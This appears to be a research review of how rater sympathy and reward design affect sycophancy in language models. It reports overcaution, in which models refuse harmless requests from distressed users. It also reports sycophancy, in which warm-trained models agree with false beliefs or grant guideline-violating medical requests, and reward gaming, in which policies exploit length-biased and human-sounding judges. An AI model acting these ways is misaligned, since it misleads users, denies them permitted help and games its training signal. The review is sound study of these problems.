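Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, came closer to measuring tone. They asked GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, with and without a remark expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement. People had written 17 of these remarks, at various intensities, and GPT-4o mini generated another 415. The model then compared the two pieces of feedback and chose the more positive one. The table shows how often it chose the feedback given after the emotional remark, so 50% means no effect:

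| Emotion | Human-written: arguments | Human-written: maths | Human-written: poems | Model-written: arguments | Model-written: maths | Model-written: poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 61% | 57% | 46% | 66% | 52% | 60% |
| Encouragement | 53% | 48% | 39% | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Anger | 47% | 52% | 40% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Insecurity | 37% | 37% | 43% | 22% | 27% | 22% |

Patel and colleagues' figures don't strongly support their conclusions that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic and that negative ones hardly matter. Human-written encouragement made the feedback on maths and poems less positive more often than not. Insecurity caused the largest shifts, making the feedback less positive in all six columns. Of the four kinds of user, the insecure one is closest to a vulnerable user, so this result is some evidence against the idea that vulnerability attracts flattery.

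Positive feedback isn't necessarily sycophantic, though, because the poem may be good. The same researchers' accuracy test measures agreement better because it included questions where the user guessed wrongly, such as by suggesting nitrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. Human-written encouragement raised accuracy from 91% to 93%, human-written insecurity left it at 92%, and the other changes were smaller than 2 points. The researchers ran no significance tests. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the remarks, answered the prompts and judged the feedback, so the results may not apply to other models.

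### Warm models agree more

The strongest evidence on agreement comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models as well as the prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, without changing the meaning or facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten replies. The models' own replies became warmer, according to both an automatic measure and human ratings.

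The original and warm models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers repeated the questions with added sentences about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. They also added wrong answers that the user believed. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the earth is flat.

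| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness had no clear effect on the gap, and deference narrowed it. The warm models' extra errors therefore depended on which feeling the user expressed.

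Emotion added less when the user also stated a wrong belief. The belief alone produced a gap of 11.0 points, and adding an emotion raised it only to 12.1, although that figure averages sadness with two emotions that seem to matter less. Most of the extra agreement came from the warmth training and the user's stated belief rather than the emotional appeal.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks:

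- **Ability and refusals.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth training still added 7.0 points of error.
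- **Cold training.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions.** Telling three models to be warm, without retraining them, also reduced accuracy in some tests, but less strongly and less consistently.

The cold models are the most convincing check because they rule out the conversations and the training procedure as the cause. They don't show which part of warmth caused the harm. The researchers defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and an informal style, so the examples may have taught validation directly. Pulipaka and colleagues' results with a firm but warm instruction suggest that a model can acknowledge users without agreeing with them.

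The result on refusals is the most relevant to the forged doctor's note. Warmth made the models agree more without making them grant more harmful requests. One reason may be that the researchers deliberately included refusals in the training conversations, which gave the models examples of declining warmly. But the harmful requests came from a standard safety test and were much more serious than a forged doctor's note, and the users didn't plead.

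No rater chose between replies in this experiment. It shows what else can change when a model learns warmth from examples, but not where ChatGPT or any other deployed chatbot got its warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the trade-off. Models may have learned it from human-written text, because people often soften the truth to be kind, or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

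Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that sycophancy is more common on personal subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog in May 2026, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People discussing a relationship are probably more emotional than average, but they also ask questions with no checkable answer and describe events that the model can't verify. Any of these could explain the difference.

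### Requests a model should decline

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 language models, playing emergency doctors, would grant requests that medical guidelines advise against. The models had instructions to be empathetic but follow the guidelines. A simulated patient asked for opioids for ordinary back pain, antibiotics for a viral infection, or a brain scan for a migraine, and repeated the request over ten exchanges using one of five tactics. One tactic was fear ("What if it's a brain tumor?"), and the others included citing studies and challenging the doctor's judgement.

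Frightened patients got what they wanted in 36.1% of conversations. The other tactics succeeded in 35.1% to 39.3%, and no difference between tactics was statistically significant. Compliance varied far more between models, from two that never complied to one that always did.

Appeals to fear therefore worked no better than made-up citations, but the study can't show whether they had any effect, because it had no comparison group of patients who simply asked. The models might have granted a third of the requests to anyone who asked ten times, even without a tactic.

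Fear may increase compliance more when granting the request would relieve it. Frightened patients got the scan in 50.5% of conversations and the opioids in 22.1%. A scan would settle whether there is a tumour, while opioids do nothing about a fear of serious illness. However, each figure comes from 95 conversations, and the models granted scans more readily than opioids whatever tactic the patient used.

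A better-controlled comparison found almost no effect on plainly harmful requests. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same request with a calm opening, such as "My thoughts are calm", and a distressed one, such as "My thoughts are racing". Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 128 harmful requests with either opening. Qwen3-8B answered only one, which had the distressed opening. Earlier work that Miao and colleagues cite found that emotional pressure can sometimes increase compliance with harmful requests.

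The distress in these prompts was unrelated to the request, whereas the student gives her father's death as her reason for needing the letter. A model might ignore racing thoughts but still give weight to a death that explains the request.

### When distress leads to refusal

Miao and colleagues' main finding points the other way. They also tested 128 harmless requests, and distress made the models less likely to answer them:

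| Model | Harmless requests left unanswered, calm | Harmless requests left unanswered, distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.4% |

These percentages are averages over three sources of requests. In raw counts, Qwen left 8 requests unanswered when the user was calm and 27 when the user was distressed. Llama's count rose from 22 to 25, which could easily be chance, so the only clear effect comes from Qwen, a small model.

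One request was for an explanation of how to write a compelling story that resembles a deception. Llama gave a calm user a list of steps, but when a distressed user asked for the same thing, it refused and suggested contacting a mental health professional or a trusted person.

Some replies comforted the user but never answered the question. When the distress came in a separate opening sentence, this happened in 10 of 128 replies for Qwen and 5 for Llama. When the researchers had a model rewrite the request to include the distress, such replies rose to 36 for Qwen and 34 for Llama, out of 124 each, and outright refusals became rare. The rewritten requests had no calm version for comparison, so the rewriting may have caused some of these failures by making the question harder to find.

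Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found a similar tendency in larger models carrying out harmless tasks with software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% when the user included a few ordinary facts about their job and hobbies, and 46.0% when they added "I have a mental health condition." More than half of the increase came before the mental health disclosure. The disclosure, which was a plain statement of fact rather than an emotional appeal, usually had a modest effect of its own, often not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

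Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8 to 27 when users expressed distress. If raters had simply taught models to give distressed people what they want, refusals should have fallen, or at most stayed the same, since there is no reason to withhold writing advice from someone who is upset.

Safety training could lead models to refuse harmless requests from distressed users. Miao and colleagues took their harmless requests from safety tests, and many of these requests superficially resemble harmful ones. A model may have learned from its safety examples to refuse risky-sounding requests from people in crisis and refer them to help. That is sensible if the person is in danger, but the model may respond the same way to a distressed novelist whose request is harmless.

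Developers have reasons to train this behaviour. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies train models to respond safely to messages about mental health, and that policies in New York and California emphasise referrals to human help. The eight models tested made referrals far more often when a message mentioned a mild symptom than when it mentioned none, and all eight made one in response to "My energy levels have not changed much." The users in the study described how they felt without asking for anything, so a referral didn't replace an answer, and for some of them it would have been good advice.

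Sympathy and safety training could also operate together. Suppose the reward gap between answering a request and refusing it is

$$g + s\,d - c\,d\,k$$

where d is 1 if the user is distressed and k is 1 if the request sounds risky, and both are otherwise 0. The bonus for helping a distressed user is s, and the penalty for answering a risky-sounding request from one is c. With invented values of g = 2, s = 0.4 and c = 1.4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these rates of refusal for harmless requests:

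| Request | Calm user | Distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds ordinary | 12% | 8% |
| Sounds risky | 12% | 27% |

A study that used only risky-sounding requests would find that distress increases refusals, and would miss the effect of sympathy. The student's request for a forged letter probably falls in between, because it is dishonest but contains few of the words that safety training targets.

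Miao and colleagues' measurements of activity inside the models are consistent with a learned link between distress and refusal. They found a pattern of activity that distinguished requests the model refused from those it answered. Distress moved harmless requests towards the refusal side by 0.21 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.16 in Llama, and barely moved harmful ones. But Llama's refusals hardly increased, even though its shift was nearly as large as Qwen's, so this pattern can't be the whole explanation. The measurements also don't show which stage of training created the link. Yildirim mentions other possible explanations for the disclosure effect, including keyword filters and learned stigma about mental illness.

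The comforting replies that never answer the user's request are easier to reconcile with raters' sympathy. A rater who feels for an upset user may prefer a reply full of reassurance to one that goes straight to the steps for writing a story. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's strain hypothesis includes a preference for replies that delay practical advice. A model could therefore learn to give more acknowledgement and less help, which is different from agreeing with users or complying with their requests.

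### The untested link

Peng and colleagues remark that pressure from patients leads doctors to provide low-value care, meaning tests and treatments with little benefit. This is an indirect reason to suspect that an appeal could also sway a rater. Pressure from patients includes insistence as well as fear. A doctor also has to face the patient and may give in to end an argument, while a rater reads the student's message on a screen and will never hear from her again.

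None of these studies tests whether an appeal in the prompt changes raters' labels and whether those labels then change which requests a model grants. Zhao, Patel, Peng, Miao, Yildirim and their colleagues all tested models that were already trained. Ibrahim and colleagues trained new ones, but on rewritten examples. The studies of preference data examined raters' choices but didn't compare the same request with and without the appeal.

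Results from finished models can't show whether raters' sympathies affected compliance. If a model forges a letter only for a grieving student, it might have learned to do so from human writing or from warm examples, without any influence from raters. If it refuses her, its raters might still have favored giving her the letter, and later safety training might have outweighed their choices. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the appeal when raters choose between responses, then train models on the resulting labels.

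## Do AI judges avoid the bias?

AI judges avoid some causes of the bias, but they can still reward agreement when the user is wrong. They don't get tired or upset. However, they learned from people's writing and often from people's preferences, and the criteria developers give them can also favour agreement. In one experiment, grading criteria for values such as supportiveness made a small model slightly more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't. But the researchers had chosen those values to produce the effect, and values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

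### What changes when a model does the judging

An AI judge doesn't tire over thousands of comparisons. Developers can also give it detailed criteria, such as giving credit for condolences but not for a forged letter. It may also help that the judge isn't talking to the grieving student. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models soften or withhold criticism more when they answer the user than when they judge the same content as a third party's.

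Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo-N1* that people differ in what comforts them, and that human raters tend to favour what they would like to hear themselves. They therefore had a language model infer each user's preferences from the conversation and judge a companion chatbot's replies from that user's point of view. This might remove the rater's own taste from the label, but such a judge may also reward whatever the user wants to hear, as Arena voters seem to do.

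Language models have also had mixed results as judges so far. They matched experts at judging empathy in Kumar and colleagues' study, but chose the more agreeable reply much more often than people did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit.

AI judges also apply the same instructions differently. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three models grade the same 28,402 replies, one flagged 42.1% of them for inappropriate agreement and another flagged 30.6%. On a human panel, individual quirks partly cancel out, but a single AI judge repeats its own in every label. Zhang and colleagues warn that an AI judge's verdicts also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that a prompt may stop working when the provider updates the model.

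### Criteria that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether well-meant criteria can make a model more sycophantic. They had Claude 4 Sonnet rate 3,602 values and groups of values, such as empathy and courtesy, on how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The values came from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI. For 200 of the values, Claude then predicted which reply in each of 20 pairs a judge focused on that value would prefer. For empathy and supportiveness, it predicted a preference for the sycophantic reply 90% of the time, compared with 55% for safety. The team selected 20 values from the 50 that scored highest on this test.

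Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics defined their value as a form of agreement. Each value also had an opposite rubric that suppressed it. The one for supportiveness rewarded appropriate doubt and honest criticism.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 30,823 prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, without using the human choices in those datasets. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored every reply from 1 to 5 under one rubric. Training made a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

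$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the reply's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Dividing by σ means that even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the judge gave seven replies to the student the same score and scored the eighth higher because it called her professor cruel. That reply would have the same advantage whether it scored one point higher or four.

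After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages on average. The figure was 36.93% for rubrics that suppressed a value and 37.89% for a neutral judge. These are the five largest gaps between paired rubrics:

| Value | What its rubric rewarded | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views and avoiding doubt | +5.98 |
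| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account without questioning it | +4.66 |
| Social harmony | Avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors | +3.97 |
| Responsiveness | Fulfilling the request without caveats or refusals | +3.73 |
| User compliance | Doing what the user asks and never disagreeing | +3.73 |

In the student's case, the first two rubrics would favour agreeing that her professor is cruel, and the last two would favour writing the letter. The empathy rubric came closer to rewarding acknowledgement, since it rewarded making users feel heard and penalised coldness.

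The average gap of 2.95 points is modest, given that the paired rubrics gave the judge nearly opposite instructions. But it grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, with no sign of levelling off. For all 20 values, the model whose judge stressed the value inappropriately agreed more often than the one whose judge suppressed it. If chance had decided each direction, all 20 would come out this way about once in a million experiments.

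The results for single values are less certain. With about 3,300 test messages per model, chance could move the gap between two models by roughly 2 points either way. Contrary to expectation, stressing mentorship produced slightly less inappropriate agreement than the neutral judge did, and suppressing empathy produced slightly more. The latter rubric rewarded factual accuracy and credited emotional validation only when it served the truth. The empathy result may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a judge that suppresses empathy will produce a more honest model.

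The main limitation is the choice of values. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Context-awareness increased it, and its rubric rewarded fitting the content to the user's evident worldview. Clinical precision reduced it, and its rubric penalised reassuring generalities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore present the main result as a demonstration that rubrics can cause sycophancy, not as an estimate of how often they do so in real products. A developer who read the social harmony rubric would probably notice the line about leaving factual errors uncorrected.

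The experiment also can't show how much GPT-OSS-120B, the judge, favours agreement. It scored every model's replies, so any such bias would affect all the scores and cancel out in the gaps between models. Such a bias could account for part of the neutral judge's 37.89%.

### A constitution that discourages sycophancy

Developers could instead tell the judge outright not to reward sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave that explicitly discourages sycophancy.

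They had a language model turn the constitution into 329 separate criteria, of which they used the 89 most relevant to their tests. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, then each read the full constitution and ranked sets of replies by how well they followed it. Each model also scored the replies on the 89 criteria. From these rankings and scores, the researchers fitted a reward:

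$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y), \qquad P(y \text{ ranked first}) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')}}$$

φᵢ is the score on criterion i, and the weight βᵢ is how much that criterion counted in the rankings. With only two replies, the second formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The method resembles Sharma and colleagues' regression on human choices, except that developers can change a weight before training on the reward.

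The researchers measured sycophancy by its effect on the model's judgement. A grader rewrote the prompt to remove any sign of what the user wanted to hear, obtained a fresh reply from the same model, and checked whether the verdict or recommendation had changed. Differences in warmth or tone didn't count. So offering the student condolences wouldn't count as sycophancy, but judging her professor more harshly because she was upset would.

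Gemma's fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution had an explicit principle against it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, the other two judges. The sign of a single weight is fairly weak evidence, though, because many of the 89 criteria overlap, and a related criterion, such as one about harsh feedback, could absorb part of the effect.

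Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. The penalty also applied when a model shifted away from the user's opinion, so a model couldn't avoid it by being contrary. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on those replies. They asked the models to rate the same piece of writing out of five, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and maths solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments.

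They also refitted the reward with a constraint that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight, and found qualitatively similar results. The constraint alone would stop Gemma's reward from increasing with sycophancy, but it allows a weight of zero, at which sycophancy has no effect on the reward. The reduction they measured came from the added penalty, which also worked for the two models whose original weights weren't clearly positive.

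A separate test shows how a criteria-based reward might block a bias in the labels. The researchers altered hiring preferences so that more of them matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with criteria-based rewards mostly did not. One criterion measured whether a reply treated men and women differently, but none recorded which sex benefited, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype. Raters' sympathy might be harder to block, because criteria that reward kindness could also capture a preference for giving in.

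These experiments selected from fixed sets of replies, so they don't show what a policy would do if it could search for new ways to raise its score. The sycophancy test also included only users who liked or disliked a text, not users in distress.

### Rewards designed for empathy

Some developers want more empathy and build a reward for it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, base theirs on a psychological theory that treats empathy as an exchange between the person who needs support and the person who gives it. The policy first writes an analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. GPT-4o mini scores three things:

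- Resonation is how well the analysis identifies the user's feelings and their causes.
- Expression is how naturally and warmly the reply conveys that understanding.
- Reception is how supported the user would probably feel.

The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{res}} + 1/r_{\text{exp}} + 1/r_{\text{rec}}}$$

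Using the harmonic mean makes it hard for warm language to make up for poor understanding. If expression and reception each score 0.9 and resonation scores 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.70, but the harmonic mean is 0.54.

A fourth score, from a "bystander", guards against empty warmth. It covers usefulness, clarity, brevity, neutrality and accuracy, and its instructions forbid raising it for emotional expressiveness alone. A low score reduces the total reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the bystander, the trained model's warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 on an emotional intelligence benchmark, but its overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100. With little or no bystander influence, they saw "ingratiating or fawning responses" that didn't solve the user's problem. These differences are small, and the benchmark's judge is also a language model. In a separate study, though,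 the 68 participants generally preferred PERM's replies to the original model's.

The bystander judge would probably be better at penalising replies that validate the student than replies that comply with her request. Its neutrality score penalises value judgements, such as calling her professor cruel. But it also rewards replies that directly address the user's concrete problem, and none of its criteria covers whether a request is honest. The reception judge has to rate replies as if it were the user, and it gives its top score only when the user would feel grateful and eager to continue. This is close to a simulated thumbs-up and carries the same risk as a real one.

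*Echo-N1* combines two rewards, one for empathy and one for sounding human. Its empathy judge compares each new reply with a reference reply and gives a reward only if the new one is better. The judge's training rewarded sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts. When it rewarded only the verdicts, the reward quickly stopped rising and performance on held-out data then declined, a sign of overfitting.

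Zhang and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on the same empathy preferences. It picked the preferred reply in 98.0% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for their own judge, although their judge faced a stricter test that required it to be right with the replies in both orders. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy soon learned to write longer replies because the conventional model scored them higher, and its replies grew to the maximum length. They trace this to the preference data, in which the better replies were usually longer. Scoring against a reference reply delayed the problem but didn't remove it.

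The reward for sounding human failed in a similar way. A judge that read only the reply identified human writing with 90.8% accuracy, but the policy learned to score well with natural-sounding sentences that made little sense in the conversation. A judge that also read the conversation was slightly less accurate, at 89.5%, and caught far fewer examples in a deliberately difficult set, yet it was the only one the team could use for training. In both cases, a developer who chose the judge with the higher test accuracy would have picked the one the policy learned to exploit.

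## How could labelling be changed to correct it?

The most promising change is to ask raters separate questions about kindness, accuracy and whether the model should grant the request, instead of asking only which reply is better. Developers could also record whether the user deserved agreement. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from related tasks, such as labelling sexist text, but developers could measure the effect on sympathy fairly cheaply by showing some raters a request that expresses distress and others the same request without it.

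### Who does the rating

Balancing a panel by age, gender or country would probably do little, since those traits barely predict who prefers a sympathetic reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still suggest more representative panels and more varied replies. The Community Alignment dataset, which was built to have both, had the smallest lean towards agreement, but its prompts and instructions also differed from those of the other datasets, so the panel may not be the reason.

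Some developers consult clinicians about sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the safety of replies from different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which outside experts reviewed. Psychiatrists and psychologists then examined more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Those models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much the clinicians' labels contributed. The experts agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the replies were desirable.

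*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together, then scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was 0.20 for empathy and validation. They disagreed more about suicide than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On the scale for stating the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies the same low score, reserving higher scores for replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to a machine. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

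Side-by-side comparisons would cancel out differences in how strict raters are overall, but they wouldn't settle what a chatbot should say. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. It may be more useful for clinicians to write criteria and label the hardest conversations than to replace crowd workers across 100,000 comparisons. Their disagreements would be kept in the record.

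### Rating as the user or as an outsider

Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, and they were the most forgiving of unsound moral claims. The effect of higher stakes also suggests that the rater's role matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the lean towards the more agreeable reply rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones in Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's paid workers may have become more careful when a bad answer could do harm, while Arena voters with a real problem may have wanted more agreement. The conversations also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

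Users' ratings can also depend on things outside the reply. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), only some participants talked to the kind of partner they had chosen, human or AI. People who chose an AI and got one gave higher ratings, but an AI judge found no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies were.

An outside assessor has no stake in the user's quarrel, but has to guess how a reply would feel to the user. Developers could therefore ask the user whether the reply made them feel understood, and ask the assessor whether it took the user's side too readily or granted something it shouldn't have. This requires two people for every reply, and the user's permission for a stranger to read the conversation.

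### Would less empathetic raters be better?

An experiment on a different labelling task suggests that recruiting less empathetic raters, or telling raters to set their feelings aside, could be the wrong way to correct for sympathy. In *Labeling In Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers identify sexist text. Some first received "cognitive empathy priming", which encouraged them to consider perspectives other than their own. Their labels matched the experts' consensus 8 to 20 percentage points more often than other workers' labels. Language models fine-tuned on the primed workers' labels also agreed with the experts about 16% better. Adding more unprimed workers did not close the gap.

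An earlier abstract about the technique, *Putting Yourself in Someone Else's Shoes*, reports that primed workers also agreed more with one another. Open models got better at the task when trained on the primed workers' labels and worse when trained on ordinary labels.

A rater may need more cognitive empathy, the kind this technique targets, to reject the forged letter, because they have to consider how the request looks to the professor and to classmates who missed the deadline and told the truth. So the evidence counts against assuming that less empathy always means better labels.

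It doesn't show that priming would help with the student's case. Experts on sexism presumably pay close attention to the people a remark is about, so a worker who imagines being one of those people will tend to move towards the experts' view. But a rater who imagines being the student might move towards the letter. Priming can also have the opposite of its intended effect, as it did on some participants in a study that Ellwood (2022) reported on in *Empathy priming unexpectedly increases rape myth acceptance among men with heightened narcissism*.

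Developers could test this by asking one group of raters to consider the student's position before choosing, another to consider the professor's, and a third to consider neither. If considering the professor's position made raters choose the letter less often without making them prefer colder replies, the problem would be that raters had been thinking mainly about the student. Developers could then correct it by asking raters to empathise with the professor as well.

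### Separate questions

Raters may be asked for only one answer even when their instructions list several criteria. *FACES* (2026), which describes a system for emotional support conversations, asked three raters to consider four criteria, including empathy and whether the support suited the user's needs "without evident risk", and then choose one reply or a tie. Raters were told to choose a tie when the replies had different strengths and neither was clearly better overall. Under that rule, a warm reply with a forged letter could easily tie with a plain, honest one, and the data would not show the conflict between warmth and honesty, which developers most need to see.

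A form for the student's case could record the parts separately:

| Question | When the rater answers it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Should a model do what this user asks? | Before seeing the replies | Whether compliance is appropriate |
| Does the reply recognise what the user feels? | For each reply | Acknowledgement |
| Does it endorse the user's account of events or of other people? | For each reply | Validation |
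| Does it do what the user asks? | For each reply | Compliance |
| Is what it says accurate? | For each reply | Accuracy |
| Which reply is better overall? | Last | The usual preference |

Answering the first question early stops a beautifully written reply from influencing the rater's view of the request.

The best evidence for separating comfort from validation comes from Chi and colleagues, who had AI judges decide whether each of nine behaviours was present and, if so, how strong it was. Across 8,930 replies, the correlation between comfort and endorsement was only 0.04, so a reply's warmth barely predicts whether it takes the user's side.

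Ordinary raters would answer some of these questions badly, though. The lay panel in that study caught only 60% of endorsements and wrongly reported endorsement in 14% of the other cases. At those rates, if one model endorsed users' accounts 20 percentage points more often than another, a lay panel would measure a difference of only about 9 points (20 × (0.60 − 0.14) = 9.2).

Raters may also give similar scores to separate questions. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists how severe a reply's potential harm was and how likely it was to occur, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for stating the limits of AI had a correlation of 0.90, while another's had a correlation of 0.05. Before paying for a longer form, a developer should check on a small sample that the extra questions add information.

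Developers also have to combine the answers into a single reward. If they add them up, a reply could lose a point for forging the letter and regain it by being warm. One solution is a rule that no reply can win by granting a request that the rater said a model should decline. That would stop a reply that forges the letter from winning, but it makes the reward depend heavily on the first question, so a rater who is too suspicious could teach the model to refuse reasonable requests.

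### Labelling whether agreement is warranted

Developers could also have people or a grader label the user's claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who built such a grader, recommend using these labels to check and reweight preference data before training, so that the data don't mainly reward agreement where users need correcting.

Suppose the user is right in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Raters choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. They have judged well, but the agreeing reply wins 75% of all pairs. A reward model that did not detect whether users were right would learn a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of agreeing. If developers gave the pairs where the user is right and the pairs where the user is wrong equal total weight, the agreeing reply would win 55% of the weighted comparisons and the gap would fall to 0.20.

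This weighting reduces precision. Each pair with a mistaken user would count nine times as much as every other pair, so the 1,000 labels would be about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting also strengthens the bias if it gives more weight to bad judgments, such as Arena's votes on unsound moral claims. Developers would need to correct those labels or collect new ones from people who weren't involved in the dispute.

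The labels for users' claims will also contain mistakes, and some claims can't be settled by anyone. A rater reading the student's message doesn't know how the professor behaved, so the form needs an option for "impossible to tell".

### Repeats, breaks and records

Preference datasets usually lack the information needed to check for strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list what is typically missing, including the material a rater saw earlier, time on task, breaks and workload. The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose also need a code that links each rater's answers.

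Most of these changes would cost little, since repeating 5% of 20,000 comparisons adds 1,000 labels and software can store the times automatically. How developers should use the results is less clear, because Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing inconsistent answers improves a reward model. Detailed records also let employers watch workers closely, so developers should store only what the checks require.

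Limiting each person's work is more expensive. In *MASCOT* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, 40 raters made at most ten comparisons each, to avoid fatigue. Under the same limit, Anthropic would have needed at least 11,800 people to collect the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, and most would have stopped just as they were getting used to the task.

Breaks are a compromise, but there is no evidence yet that they change which replies people prefer. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters a break every 30 or 90 minutes, then comparing their choices on similar prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay, psychological support and limits on distressing material might improve the data as well as the workers' lives. They present this as an additional reason for better conditions, separate from the ethical one.

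### Finding and repairing bad labels

Developers can also look for unwanted preferences in labels they already have. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a tool that finds them without a list of suspects. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool subtracts one reply's list from the other's.
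2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into simpler parts, describes the difference using 32 features. On average, only four are active for any pair.
3. GPT-5 reads several pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep only features whose descriptions fit.
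4. A regression estimates how each feature affects raters' choices.

The regression is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where z is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. Including ℓ keeps a taste for long replies from passing as a taste for something else. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. They also fitted what people said about their own choices. In Community Alignment, at least one active feature matched the rater's written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

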